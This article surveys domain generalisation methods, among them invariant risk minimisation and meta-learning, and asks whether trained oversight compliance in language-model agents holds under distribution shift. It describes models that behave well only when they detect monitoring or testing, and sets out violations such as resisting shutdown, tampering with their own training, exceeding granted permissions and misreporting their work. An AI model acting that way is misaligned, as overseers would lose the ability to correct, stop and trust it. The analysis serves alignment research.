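# Domain generalisation methods and whether they preserve trained behaviour under distribution shift

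## What it means for a trained behaviour to survive a change of setting

Domain generalisation is the study of how to train a model on several known settings so that it works in a new one without further training. The usual illustration is a thought experiment from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019), in which an image classifier is trained to tell cows from camels. Most of the cow photographs show green pasture, and most of the camel photographs show desert. The classifier does well on similar photographs but fails on an easy picture of a cow on a sandy beach, because it has learned to associate green landscapes with cows and beige ones with camels. Training did not penalise this, since landscape did predict the animal in photographs from those places.

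In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) tested a commercial image recogniser on photographs of cows. Its labels for cows on an Alpine pasture included "cow" with a confidence of 0.99, but its top labels for cows on a beach were water, beach and seashore. They then measured the effect with camera traps, heat- or motion-triggered cameras that stay in one spot, so the background hardly changes between pictures. A classifier trained on ten locations in the American Southwest had an error rate of 19.06% on new pictures from those locations and 41.04% on pictures from locations it had not seen. The species were the same and came in similar proportions, so a different mix of animals probably does not explain the gap. Cropping each picture to the animal lowered the error rates to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than double the first. Those figures are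 for a 2018 network, but the problem persists. *WildIng* (2026) is also about recognising wildlife across regions, with the African savanna and the American Southwest as its two test beds.

### Domains and pooled training

A domain is one setting from which data come, such as one camera location, one hospital or one drawing style. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2021) defines it as data drawn from one joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input, such as a photograph, and Y is the correct label, such as the species shown. The developer has labelled data from several training domains and wants low error in a further domain that supplied no data. Researchers imitate this with a held-out domain, which they keep out of training and use only for testing. For example, they can train on the sketches, cartoons and paintings in a popular image benchmark and test on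 its photographs.

Domain adaptation is a related but easier problem because the developer has data from the target setting during training, usually without labels, and can fit the model to them. But a hospital using adaptation has to repeat the work for every new patient or machine. Domain generalisation uses no target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) point out in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* that it therefore has to assume that something stays the same between the training domains and the unseen one, and that algorithms differ in what they assume.

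The problem goes back to *Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), in which Blanchard, Lee and Scott used expert-sorted blood cells from ten patients to train a method to sort the cells of 25 others. Its error rate was 2.29%, against 2.32% for a method that simply pooled the training data, though it also used each new patient's unlabelled cells. Muandet, Balduzzi and Schölkopf named the problem in *Domain Generalization via Invariant Feature Representation* (2013) and looked for features that carry over to new patients without retraining.

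Simply mixing the data is the baseline for everything that follows. Call it pooled training; the literature calls it empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Write θ for the model's weights and Lₛ(θ) for its average loss on domain s, where the loss is a number that grows as the answers get worse. With S training domains of equal size, pooled training looks for the weights that minimise

L(θ) = (1/S) · [L₁(θ) + L₂(θ) + … + L_S(θ)].

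If the domains differ in size, mixing the examples gives the larger ones more weight.

Pooling training data from different settings discards the record of which example came from where. Arjovsky and colleagues suppose that 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on grass, and 90% in another's. The difference between those two numbers is the evidence that grass is not part of what makes an animal a cow. Shuffling the two sets together leaves a single figure of about 85% and removes that evidence.

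An invariant feature is a property of the input that has the same relation to the right answer in every domain, such as an animal's shape when the task is to identify the animal. A spurious cue predicts the right answer in the training domains but not in every domain.

*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (Shi, Seely and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example with four yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no answer. Feature 1 gives the right answer 93% of the time in every domain. Each domain also has its own cue, which is right 97% of the time in that domain and 57% of the time elsewhere: feature 2 in one training domain, feature 3 in the other, and feature 4 in the test domain. Pooled training produced a model that relied mainly on features 2 and 3. It scored 97% on the training domains and 57% on the test domain, where feature 1 alone would have scored 93%. By the formula above, this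 was not a mistake, because feature 1 alone would also have scored only 93% on the training domains.

One more definition prepares the ground for the methods. The loss gradient of a domain, Gₛ = ∂Lₛ/∂θ, is a list with one number per weight: how fast the loss on that domain rises as the weight increases. Training takes small steps against the gradient. Suppose a step of size α follows the gradient of domain 1 only. The loss on domain 2 then changes by approximately

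−α · (G₁ · G₂),

where G₁ · G₂ is the gradient inner product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results). When it is positive, a small step that helps one domain also helps the other. When it is negative, the same step does damage there. Pooled training follows the average gradient in either case.

### Three ways in which a setting can change

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers different kinds of change, which need different remedies.

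The distribution of inputs, P(X), may change between the two settings while the probability of each answer given the input, P(Y|X), stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives the textbook definitions. For example, a language model might be trained on English customer-service chats and then used in a long programming session in Korean. The right response to a request to exceed the model's permissions is the same in both settings.

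The relation between the input and the correct answer may change instead, so that P(Y|X) differs. This is called concept shift. In its pure form, the same input requires a different answer. This is rare when the input is a complete photograph, because a picture of a cow on a beach should be labelled "cow" in both settings. Far more often, the answer's relation to one part of the input changes, as when grass appears with cows in the training pictures but not in the new ones.

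Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, turned these ideas into quantities. Let z be a feature that does not determine the answer, with distribution p in training and q in testing. Then

diversity shift = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that occur in only one of the two settings;

correlation shift = ½ ∫ √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values that occur in both.

Diversity shift and correlation shift both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose half the training pictures have green backgrounds and half have beige ones, with cows in 90% of the green pictures and 10% of the beige. If the test pictures have the same mix of backgrounds but the percentages are reversed, the diversity shift is 0 and the correlation shift is 0.8. If all the test pictures are taken indoors, a background absent from training, the diversity shift is 1 and the correlation shift is 0. *Rethinking GA2Ms*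 (2026) uses the same division and treats diversity shift as a generalisation of covariate shift.

Measuring a shift helps because people cannot always see it. Ye and colleagues found an appreciable correlation shift between ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and ImageNet-V2, a variant that looks practically the same but on which networks do worse. Spurious cues can also be hard to identify from the training data, because a cue that holds equally well in every training domain looks like an invariant feature. For this reason, *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), on text classification, deliberately varies the strength of the cues between training sets.

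Finally, the model itself may change. When a developer or a customer trains it further on new material, the weights θ that produced the behaviour become different weights θ′. The behaviour could then disappear even if the deployment matched the original training exactly, with the same inputs and the same right answers. The definition of domain generalisation holds θ fixed between training and testing, so a method can handle new inputs and changed relations and still offer no protection against later training. This kind of change is common for language models because companies routinely fine-tune them, that is, train them briefly on narrower data.

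### From right answers to kept behaviour

All the figures above come from classification, mostly of images, so applying the same vocabulary to a language model's behaviour is an analogy and needs some care.

The input becomes everything the model can see when it acts: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tools. The right answer becomes any acceptable action, and there may be many. A domain becomes a kind of deployment, such as a tutoring chat or a coding agent with access to a company's servers. Within a deployment, a context is one way of presenting the same request or situation. For example, a request to skip an approval step can be polite, urgent or buried in a long document. The loss becomes a violation rate, v_d, which is the share of cases in deployment d where the model does what it was trained not to do.

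When has such a behaviour been preserved? Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, compare three yardsticks for a classifier's error, and each has a direct counterpart here:

- the average of v_d over deployments, weighted by how often each occurs;
- the maximum of v_d over all deployments;
- the α-quantile, the smallest rate t such that v_d ≤ t with probability at least α for a randomly drawn deployment.

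Suppose a model has twenty equally common deployments, nineteen with a violation rate of 0.1% and one with a rate of 40%. The average is about 2.1%, which sounds tolerable but isn't the rate in any of them. The quantile at α = 0.95 is 0.1%, because exactly 95% of the deployments have that rate, so only the maximum shows the 40% rate.

Eastwood and colleagues argue for the quantile over the maximum because nobody can guarantee worst-case performance without restricting how domains may differ, and because models built for the worst case tend to be overcautious about events that rarely happen. Arjovsky and colleagues, who define their goal as a maximum, note that the set of all environments would include one in which somebody has switched off the Sun.

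For oversight, the maximum violation rate across domains is a better measure than a quantile. A quantile treats deployments as random draws, but a person who wants a model to ignore its limits will search for a setting where it does, and can then return to that setting every time. Here, a trained behaviour is "preserved" if the violation rate stays low in the worst unseen domain, within a range of deployments that the tester has stated in advance. A model that refuses all work would also meet this standard, so a violation rate means little without a measure of useful work.

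Averaging across the contexts of a single case is misleading in the same way. Group-level accuracy is the share of cases in which the model behaves correctly in every context. If a model behaves correctly 95% of the time in each of ten contexts, its average accuracy is 95%. Its group-level accuracy is also 95% if the failures all fall on the same cases, but about 60% if they fall independently and 50% if no two fall on the same case.

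### Oversight compliance as a set of acts

The behaviour of most concern here is oversight compliance: accepting correction and shutdown, staying within granted permissions and reporting honestly to the people responsible. It must be defined by observable acts, since evaluators cannot score an attitude directly. They can take such acts from the section on safe behaviours in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and from the rules on scope and side effects in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025).

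| Part | A complying model | A violation that a tester can record |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | leaves legitimate retraining and adjustment alone | it tampers with its own training or hides a behaviour from the people who would correct it |
| Shutdown | stops on a legitimate order, or when the agreed time runs out | it keeps acting afterwards, or disables the timer |
| Permissions | works within the agreed scope and asks before widening it | it uses a tool, an account or money outside the scope without approval |
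| Reporting | gives an accurate account of what it did | its report contradicts the log |

OpenAI says the model must notify the user and seek approval for any out-of-scope action, even if the action seems to be in the user's best interest. Disagreement is not a violation, and Anthropic wants Claude to be able to object through channels that the people responsible would endorse. Both companies' documents describe intended conduct, and OpenAI states that its production models do not yet fully behave as its document describes.

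Whether a model should follow an instruction also depends on who gives it. If somebody steals Claude's weights, Anthropic does not want the model to support the thief's attempts at control. OpenAI gives no authority by default to instructions inside quoted text or tool results, so the model must follow "stop work now" if the user types it, but need not if the words appear on a web page. The invariant feature is therefore the authority behind an instruction and what that authority has permitted. An official tone is a spurious cue, however well it predicted real authority in training. A mention of monitoring is also a spurious cue if the model complied in training only when one appeared.

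### Where the analogy with classification weakens

Even if a method kept image classifiers accurate in unseen domains, there would still be two reasons to doubt that it keeps a language model compliant.

The right answer is harder to verify for an agent's behaviour than for a picture. For the camera-trap pictures, biologists supplied the species, and between three and ten paid workers drew boxes around each animal. Any disputes would have been about what was in the picture. A grader deciding whether an agent's report was honest has to compare it with a log that may run to thousands of steps. Deciding whether an action was within bounds can be even harder, because Anthropic's standard extends to actions that the people responsible "would prohibit if asked", and the grader has to judge what they would have said without anyone having asked them.

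Missed violations distort the loss, and the distortion can differ between domains. Suppose graders catch every violation in short chats but only one in five in long technical sessions. If the true violation rates are 2% in the chats and 5% in the long sessions, the measured rates will be 2% and 1%. Any objective that compares domains by their losses would then treat the long sessions as safer. Worse, training against these grades rewards violations that graders overlook.

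The other reason is that the model may recognise the setting it is in. A language model, unlike a picture classifier, can pick up signs that it is probably being tested, which is known as test awareness, and act on them. The fact of being tested then works like the green pasture, because it is present in every held-out domain the developer can construct, however much those domains differ in language, tools or subject, and may be missing from real use. Anthropic asks Claude to behave consistently whether or not it thinks somebody is observing it, and OpenAI asks its models to treat side effects as real even when a simulation seems likely. A good score across held-out domains cannot by itself confirm that a model does either.

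## Choosing the training domains, and what they can guarantee

Training domains can show that a cue, such as a sign of being tested, is spurious only if its relation to the right answer changes between domains. If the relation stays the same across them, the developer has to assume that it will also hold in the target domain.

Training data can contradict such an assumption but never confirm it, because the assumption concerns a domain that supplied no data. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, point out that adding a single unrelated domain to the possible targets breaks whatever regularity the training domains share. Error bounds also depend on the unseen domain. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, derives a bound with a term for the statistical distance between the training and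 target domains, and concedes that nothing can reduce this term during training.

### Why training losses cannot separate a cue from an invariant feature

Suppose a developer trains an agent to stop when the person responsible orders it to. In every training domain, genuine stop orders come with a notice that the session is monitored. False ones, such as the words "stop now" on a web page, come without the notice. Let v(x) be 1 if the order in input x is genuine and 0 if it is false, and let c(x) be 1 if the notice is present and 0 if it is absent. Model A stops when v(x) = 1, and model B stops when c(x) = 1. On every training input v(x) = c(x), so

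A(x) = B(x), therefore ℓ(A(x), y) = ℓ(B(x), y), therefore Lₛ(A) = Lₛ(B) for every training domain s,

where y is the right answer and ℓ is the loss on one example. The average of the domain losses is the same for both models. So are the largest loss, the spread between the losses, and anything else that depends only on outputs and right answers. More examples from these domains do not help, and neither do new domains in which the notice still accompanies every genuine order. The models differ only on a genuine order without a notice and on a false order with one, and neither case occurs in training.

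*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, applies this argument to alignment. Training data determine a model's behaviour only on a narrow range of inputs, and infinitely many functions match the data there but differ elsewhere. Which function the model learns depends on its inductive biases, the tendencies that come from its optimiser, architecture, data order and similar choices.

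The problem also arises when the cue is imperfect. Suppose the cue is right 90% of the time in every training domain and the invariant feature is right 75% of the time, with the same pattern of errors in each domain. The predictor that uses the cue now has the lower loss. Comparing domains does not help either, because the cue is as stable across them as the invariant feature.

However, some objectives use the gradients of the loss with respect to the network's weights, and these gradients can differ between two models with identical outputs. For example, suppose a network with four weights outputs a₁b₁v + a₂b₂c, where v is the invariant feature and c is the cue. Setting a₁ = b₁ = 1 and the other weights to 0 gives a model that uses only the invariant feature. Setting a₂ = 2, b₂ = ½ and the other weights to 0 gives a model that uses only the cue. The two models' outputs agree on all the training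 data, but the gradient inner product between two training domains is proportional to 1² + 1² = 2 for the first model and (½)² + 2² = 4.25 for the second. An objective that rewards a large inner product would therefore favour the cue. If the weights were swapped, so that the invariant feature had the 2 and the ½, the same objective would favour the invariant feature. The preference comes from how the network represents each feature, and the data contain no evidence for it.

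Such a preference could still help if networks tended to represent invariant features in the favoured way, but there is some reason to expect the opposite. Arjovsky and colleagues observe that spurious cues are often simpler to detect than the real phenomenon, so a bias towards simple solutions can favour those cues.

### Invariant risk minimisation

If a cue's strength varies between training domains, that variation is evidence a training method can use, and invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is the best-known attempt to do so. Arjovsky and colleagues divide a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. They look for a representation on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. For the usual losses, this requires the expected answer given the features, E[Y | Φ(X) = h], to be equal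 across domains for every value h that the domains share. Grass fails this condition if it appears with cows more often in one country than in another, because the best weight to put on it then differs.

Searching for such a representation directly is hard, because each candidate requires solving a separate optimisation problem in every domain. The practical version, IRMv1, lets the network output a score Φ(x), multiplies it by a dummy classifier w fixed at 1, and minimises

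Σₛ [ Lₛ(Φ) + λ · (∂Lₛ(w·Φ)/∂w at w = 1)² ].

The derivative is zero in a domain if scaling all the scores slightly up or down would not lower the loss there. A predictor that relies on a cue of varying strength tends to be overconfident where the cue is weak and underconfident where it is strong, so its derivative is usually nonzero in at least one of those domains. λ sets how much this penalty counts against ordinary accuracy. Because the derivative is with respect to w rather than the network's weights, the penalty depends only on the outputs and the right answers, so models A and B above would receive the same penalty.

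Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which consists of handwritten digits coloured red or green. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are deliberately flipped, so the digit's shape predicts the label correctly 75% of the time. Colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Training on the pooled data gave 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. IRMv1 gave 70.8% and 66.9%. No predictor that ignores colour could exceed 75%.

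That result depends partly on how Arjovsky and colleagues chose IRMv1's hyperparameters. According to Kamath and colleagues, the choice was based partly on performance in the test domain, which a developer cannot measure when that domain is unseen. Kamath and colleagues reran the comparison with random hyperparameters and a squared loss, and IRMv1 still clearly beat pooled training. But choosing among the runs by their training objective would have selected a model that did notably worse in the test domain than one that always outputs zero.

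### How many domains IRM needs, and when it fails anyway

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) works out how many domains IRM needs in a simple model of the data. Each example has some invariant features and d spurious ones whose averages change from domain to domain. The network's input is a linear mixture of these features, and there are unlimited examples from each of S domains. If S > d, every useful solution that satisfies IRM's condition ignores the spurious features. If S ≤ d, some solution satisfies the condition, uses spurious features and has a strictly lower training loss than the best invariant predictor, so IRM selects a predictor that uses spurious features even if the optimisation works perfectly.

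A weighted combination of cues passes as invariant if its relation to the answer is the same in every training domain, so each domain adds one equation that the weights must satisfy. With d cues, the weights can satisfy up to d such equations. Individually unstable cues can therefore form a combination that looks stable, and only another domain would expose it. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct solutions that use no invariant features and still do better than the invariant predictor in every training domain where the cues are strong enough.

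If the mixture is not linear, the number of training domains no longer provides a guarantee. Rosenfeld and colleagues describe a predictor that ignores the cues for inputs close to the training domains and uses them everywhere else. It matches the ideal invariant predictor on all but a tiny fraction of the training data, and its IRM penalty is close to zero. In a sufficiently distant domain it behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data, and if the cues there are reversed, it is wrong almost every time. This proves that the objective permits such a predictor, but not that ordinary training would find it. Training domains that cover the whole space of possible cues would exclude it, but Rosenfeld and colleagues expect pooled training to do just as well in that case.

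IRMv1 has its own problem, because its penalty is weaker than IRM's original condition. Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no inputs, shape and colour. Shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time in every domain, while colour did so 80% and 75% of the time in the two training domains and 10% in the test domain. The table gives the squared losses, and its third column is for the solution that IRMv1 approaches as λ grows.

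| Domain | Pooled training | Full IRM | IRMv1, very large λ | Always output zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, colour right 80% | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Training, colour right 75% | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
| Test, colour right 10% | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.50 |

IRMv1, the practical version, relies on colour even more than pooled training does. Its penalty is zero in all three domains, including the reversed one, because it measures only whether rescaling the scores would help, not whether a given score means the same thing in every domain. Kamath and colleagues could add any number of domains in which colour was right more than 72% of the time without changing the solution. When they trained actual networks on coloured digits with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as pooled training, so the failure was milder in practice than in theory.

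Sampling noise can make the problem worse. In another two-input example, Kamath and colleagues shifted the error rates in three training domains by at most half a percentage point, about as much as a finite sample might. The solution for very large λ then collapsed to always outputting zero. A results table in *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) shows a similar collapse. With one of two optimisation methods, IRMv1 had training and test losses of 0.69 on two versions of Colored MNIST, the same as a constant 50% guess. On one version, pooled training had a test loss of 1.44, so the useless constant guess looked like an improvement. With the better optimiser, the paper's own variant of IRM reached losses of 0.64 and 0.29 on the two versions, compared with 0.58 and 0.24 for an ideal reference.

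Kamath and colleagues also prove a positive result for inputs and answers with finitely many possible values. If the domains' probabilities vary analytically with some underlying parameter, so that any small stretch of the curve determines the rest, almost any two different domains are enough to find everything that is invariant under the full IRM condition. If the probabilities only vary continuously, even infinitely many training domains may not be enough, because the curve can change direction outside the range they cover. The number of domains therefore matters less than how regularly the probabilities change between them, which can't be determined from the training data.

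Finding the right invariances may not guarantee good performance in every domain either. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, two features are both truly invariant, but the second is often absent in some domains. If the second feature is common in training, IRM selects it over the first, and in the worst domains IRM then does hardly better than making no prediction.

### How many domains suffice in general

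In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) address the question without assuming anything about cues. They assume that n training domains are drawn at random from some family, and that at least one predictor in the class under consideration does reasonably well in every domain of the family. The goal is to find a predictor with an error rate of at most τ in nearly all new domains drawn the same way.

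Their answer depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, d. Given the threshold τ and a margin α, a class of predictors shatters a set of domains if, for every way of dividing the set into two groups, some predictor in the class has an error rate below τ − α in each domain of the first group and above τ in each domain of the second. The dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. It measures how freely predictors in the class can succeed in some domains while failing in others.

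The training method is to choose the predictor with the smallest maximum error over the training domains. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of new domains in which its error rate exceeds τ is then at most of the order of

(d · log² n + log(1/δ)) / n.

This holds if the best predictor's error rate is below τ by slightly more than α. Dwork and colleagues also prove that, apart from the logarithmic factor, no method can do much better in the hardest cases. As a rough guide, the constant in their proof implies that in those cases, with d = 10, getting the share of failing domains down to 1% takes at least 63 training domains.

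An example adapted from the paper illustrates the definition. Predictor 1 has an error rate of 0.3 in every domain. Predictor 2 has an error rate of 0 in half of the domains and 0.5 in the other half. Pooled training selects predictor 2, whose average error rate is 0.25. Minimising the maximum error selects predictor 1 if the sample includes at least one domain where predictor 2 has an error rate of 0.5, and the chance that ten random domains include none is about one in a thousand. With τ = 0.4 and α = 0.05, the two predictors shatter any one of these domains, since predictor 1 does well there and predictor 2 does badly. Shattering two domains would take four predictors, one for each pattern of success and failure, so the dimension is 1.

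For language models the dimension could be very large. If a developer could train a network to comply in any chosen subset of k deployments and violate its limits in the rest, then networks of that kind shatter all k deployments, and good behaviour in some implies nothing about behaviour in the others. Experiments discussed later, with models trained on context-dependent behaviour, suggest that developers have considerable freedom to do this. Dwork and colleagues prove that the dimension is at most of the order of V · log(1/α), where V is the VC dimension, a standard measure of a class's flexibility on single inputs. That bound is probably far too high to be useful for a network with billions of weights, and Dwork and colleagues say the dimension itself is generally hard to compute.

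The theorem has two other limits when applied to oversight compliance. Developers choose their training domains, usually for convenience, rather than drawing them at random from future deployments. The theorem also gives only a quantile guarantee, which covers most new domains, so a person who looks for the worst setting can defeat it. It does support training on the maximum loss, which can find a predictor that is acceptable everywhere, if one exists, when training on the average loss does not.

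### When the right answer depends on the setting

All of this assumes that one predictor is good in every domain. Sometimes none is, because the same input has different right answers in different domains. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (Zhu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which is the pure form of the previous section's concept shift. It compares the best predictor that uses only the input with the best one that also uses a description of the domain, such as an annotator's age or a sample of a reviewer's other writing.

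The guarantee uses two numbers. The first, γ, is the smallest gap between the probabilities of the most likely and second most likely answers, given the input and the description. The second, ε, is the chance that two independently drawn descriptions have different best answers for the same random input. Seeing the description lowers the best achievable error rate by at least γ · ε / 2.

Suppose half of an agent's deployments let it send e-mail freely, half require approval, and one request in five involves e-mail. The right action is certain once the rule is known, so γ = 1. Two random deployments have different rules half the time, so ε = 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the guaranteed gain is 5 percentage points. The actual gain is 10 points, because a model that cannot see the rule will get half of the e-mail requests wrong however it is trained.

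Zhu and colleagues tested the idea on text and images. On sentences whose annotators disagreed about 40% of the time, a small language model reached 49.1% accuracy with pooled training and 48.1% with IRM. Adding the annotator's demographic profile to the input raised accuracy to 90.5%. That gain is surprisingly large, and the profile may come close to identifying individual annotators. The result on Amazon reviews is probably a better guide, since the reviewers in the test set were absent from training. There, adding 20 of the reviewer's other texts raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.4%. On PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, they tested three families of image models, each in a small and a large size. Adding a description of the style raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points for the small models and by 0 to 0.8 points for the large ones. The correct label for a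 dog is the same in every style, so the description had little to add. Zhu and colleagues offer this as an explanation for why pooled training does well on image benchmarks such as DomainBed.

The developer of an agent has to decide which parts of its behaviour should vary with the setting. What the agent may do without asking should vary, because the people responsible grant different permissions in different places. In every setting, it should stay within those permissions, report honestly and stop on a legitimate order. The natural way to get both the variation and the consistency is to put the granted scope into the input and train one rule, "act within the stated scope", in every domain. Leaving the scope out and demanding identical behaviour everywhere would make the agent too timid in some deployments and too free in others.

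More information about the domain can also do harm. In Zhu and colleagues' theory, an extra description can never raise the best achievable error rate, but only on average over domains from the same source as the training domains. A label such as "internal evaluation" also describes the domain. If the model sees the label in training and it happens to coincide with compliance, it becomes another spurious cue. Permissions should reach the model through a channel that outsiders cannot fake, and details that should not affect the model's behaviour should vary freely or be absent.

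### Which domains to train on and which to hold out

Splitting one large data set at random does not create domains, because every part follows the same distribution. Arjovsky and colleagues add that splitting by an arbitrary variable can be worse, since it may create spurious cues and destroy the invariance the developer wanted. For instance, if a developer sorted an agent's logs by whether a supervisor later complained, the domains would differ in how often the agent had misbehaved, and ordinary features of the work would start to predict the right answer. It is safer to sort by something settled before the agent acts, such as the customer, the language or the tools.

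The first factors to vary are those the model could use as a shortcut. If the developer can identify such a cue, balancing it within each domain works better than varying its strength between domains. When half of the genuine stop orders and half of the false ones come with a monitoring notice, the notice alone doesn't predict whether an order is genuine, so even pooled training doesn't reward relying on it. Each domain also needs cases with different right answers, because an agent that sees only genuine stop orders can succeed by always stopping.

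Training domains need variety to guard against cues that nobody has thought of. The number of levels a factor needs depends on its kind. Two are enough for a factor that is either present or absent. Languages and tools can take many values, and the model will meet new ones, so training needs several levels to make it hard to learn each one separately. For a quantity such as session length, training should include the longest sessions expected in use because, according to Arjovsky and colleagues, there is no reason to expect success outside the range of the training inputs without prior knowledge.

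Seven on-off factors have 128 combinations, but a standard experimental design needs only eight domains to make every pair of settings occur together equally often, so that no factor predicts another. Rosenfeld and colleagues' linear theorem also requires eight domains for seven spurious features. Real text has far more than seven such features, so neither calculation is a guarantee.

A plan for oversight compliance might look like the one below. It is based on the arguments above, which rest on theorems and small classification experiments rather than trials on agents.

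| Factor | In training | Held out for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring notice | present and absent, equally often with genuine and false orders | a statement that monitoring is off |
| Language | several, from different families | one from a further family |
| Tools | chat, code and e-mail | a tool that is new to the model |
| Session length | one message up to the longest expected | the longest sessions, in the held-out language |
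| Granted scope | narrow and wide, always stated | a scope that changes partway through |

The developer should hold out a whole level of a factor, or a combination of levels, rather than a random tenth of the examples. A random tenth contains the same cues as the rest, so model B from the beginning of this section would pass. The held-out domains should also include the planned deployment that differs most from training, since results on an easy domain give little information about a hard one.

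The number of held-out domains limits what a clean result can show. If a finished model stays below the agreed violation rate in all of n domains drawn at random, then with 95% confidence the share of domains in which it would exceed that rate is at most about 3/n. For 20 domains the exact bound is 14%, and getting it below 5% takes about 60 domains. Twenty variations on one coding task count for much less than 20 domains. Even these bounds are optimistic, because developers pick their test domains instead of drawing them at random.

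## Meta-learning: simulating the shift during training

Testing a model on a held-out domain shows whether it copes with a new setting, but only after training. *Learning to Generalize* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2018) introduced meta-learning for domain generalisation (MLDG), which imitates that test in every training iteration by treating some of the training domains as if they were unseen.

### One iteration of MLDG

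Each iteration has five steps:

1. Split the training domains at random into meta-train domains and meta-test domains.
2. Compute the average loss F(θ) on the meta-train domains and its gradient F′(θ).
3. Take a trial step to temporary weights θ′ = θ − αF′(θ).
4. Compute the average loss on the meta-test domains at the temporary weights, G(θ′).
5. Discard θ′ and change the original weights θ so as to reduce both losses.

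The objective is therefore to minimise

F(θ) + β · G(θ − αF′(θ)),

where α is the length of the trial step and β is the weight on the meta-test loss. The next iteration draws a new split, so over time every domain plays both parts. After training, the developer uses θ as it stands. If α = 0, the trial step goes nowhere and the objective is F(θ) + βG(θ), which is pooled training apart from the weighting of the domains.

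A meta-test domain is a training domain despite its name, because its examples change the weights. A low meta-test loss is therefore no evidence about unseen settings, and the developer still needs separate held-out domains. MLDG can also simulate only the shifts that occur between the training domains. If a monitoring notice accompanies every genuine stop order in all of those domains, no simulated shift will include a genuine stop order without the notice.

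MLDG adapts MAML, which Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017) designed for a different problem in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*. MAML minimises the sum over tasks of Lᵢ(θ − αLᵢ′(θ)), so the trial step and the evaluation use the same task, normally with different examples. The aim is to find starting weights from which a few steps on a new task greatly improve performance. The developer then has to take those steps using examples from the target (one or five per class in the image tests). Domain generalisation has no such examples, so MLDG evaluates the trial step on other domains and omits the final adaptation. Finn and colleagues describe MAML as making the loss on new tasks highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, which is a doubtful property for a behaviour that has to survive later fine-tuning.

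### What the trial step rewards

A Taylor expansion shows how the objective differs from pooled training. For a short trial step,

G(θ − αF′) ≈ G(θ) − α · (F′ · G′) + ½α² · F′ᵀHF′,

where both gradients are taken at θ and H is the matrix of second derivatives of G, which measures how quickly its slope changes. Li and colleagues keep only the first two terms, so the whole objective becomes

F(θ) + βG(θ) − αβ · F′(θ) · G′(θ).

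The first two terms are the pooled losses. The third is the gradient inner product with a minus sign, so minimising the objective favours weights where a step that helps the meta-train domains also helps the meta-test domains. Pooled training lacks this term and may concentrate on whichever domain is easiest to improve.

This could favour invariant features. In the four-feature example from Shi and colleagues, putting more weight on feature 2 helps a lot in the first training domain and little in the second, while feature 1 helps equally in both. But the inner product also depends on how the network represents each feature, which can favour the cue, as in the earlier example with four weights.

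The approximation is accurate only when the trial step is short relative to the curvature. Suppose the model has a single weight, both slopes are 1 and the second derivative of G is 20. With α = 0.01, the first-order term predicts that the meta-test loss will fall by 0.01, and it falls by 0.009. With α = 0.1, the predicted fall is 0.1, but the loss does not change. With α = 0.2, the loss rises by 0.2. MLDG still minimises its own objective in such cases, because it computes G at the temporary weights, but "rewarding gradients that agree" no longer describes what it does.

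Even with short steps, the reward has two weaknesses. The inner product grows with the lengths of the gradients as well as their agreement, so steeper losses can raise it. It also vanishes when the model fits all the training domains perfectly, because F′ and G′ are then zero for every split. The trial step leaves the parameters unchanged and the update is zero, as in pooled training. Models A and B from the previous section, one of which obeys genuine stop orders and the other the monitoring notice, would both fit the training domains perfectly. MLDG can influence which of them training reaches, but it won't move the model away from the wrong one once training reaches it.

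### Second derivatives and how to avoid them

The update needs the gradient of G(θ − αF′(θ)) with respect to the original weights. By the chain rule this is

(I − αF″(θ)) · G′(θ′),

where I is the identity matrix and F″ is the matrix of second derivatives of F. For a network with 300 million weights, F″ would have 9 × 10¹⁶ entries. Software avoids building it by computing only its product with G′, but this takes an additional backward pass through the network. Qin, Lee and Tu (2026), in *Source-Directed Trajectory Perturbation at First-Order Cost for Domain Generalization*, use a cheaper first-order version that drops F″ and updates the weights with F′(θ) + βG′(θ′). It needs two gradient computations per iteration, against one for pooled training.

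Omitting second derivatives from MAML reduces accuracy only slightly in some settings. Finn and colleagues tested this on an image task with five new classes and one example of each. Accuracy was 48.70% with second derivatives and 48.07% without them, a difference well within the margin of error, and omitting them made the network computation roughly 33% faster.

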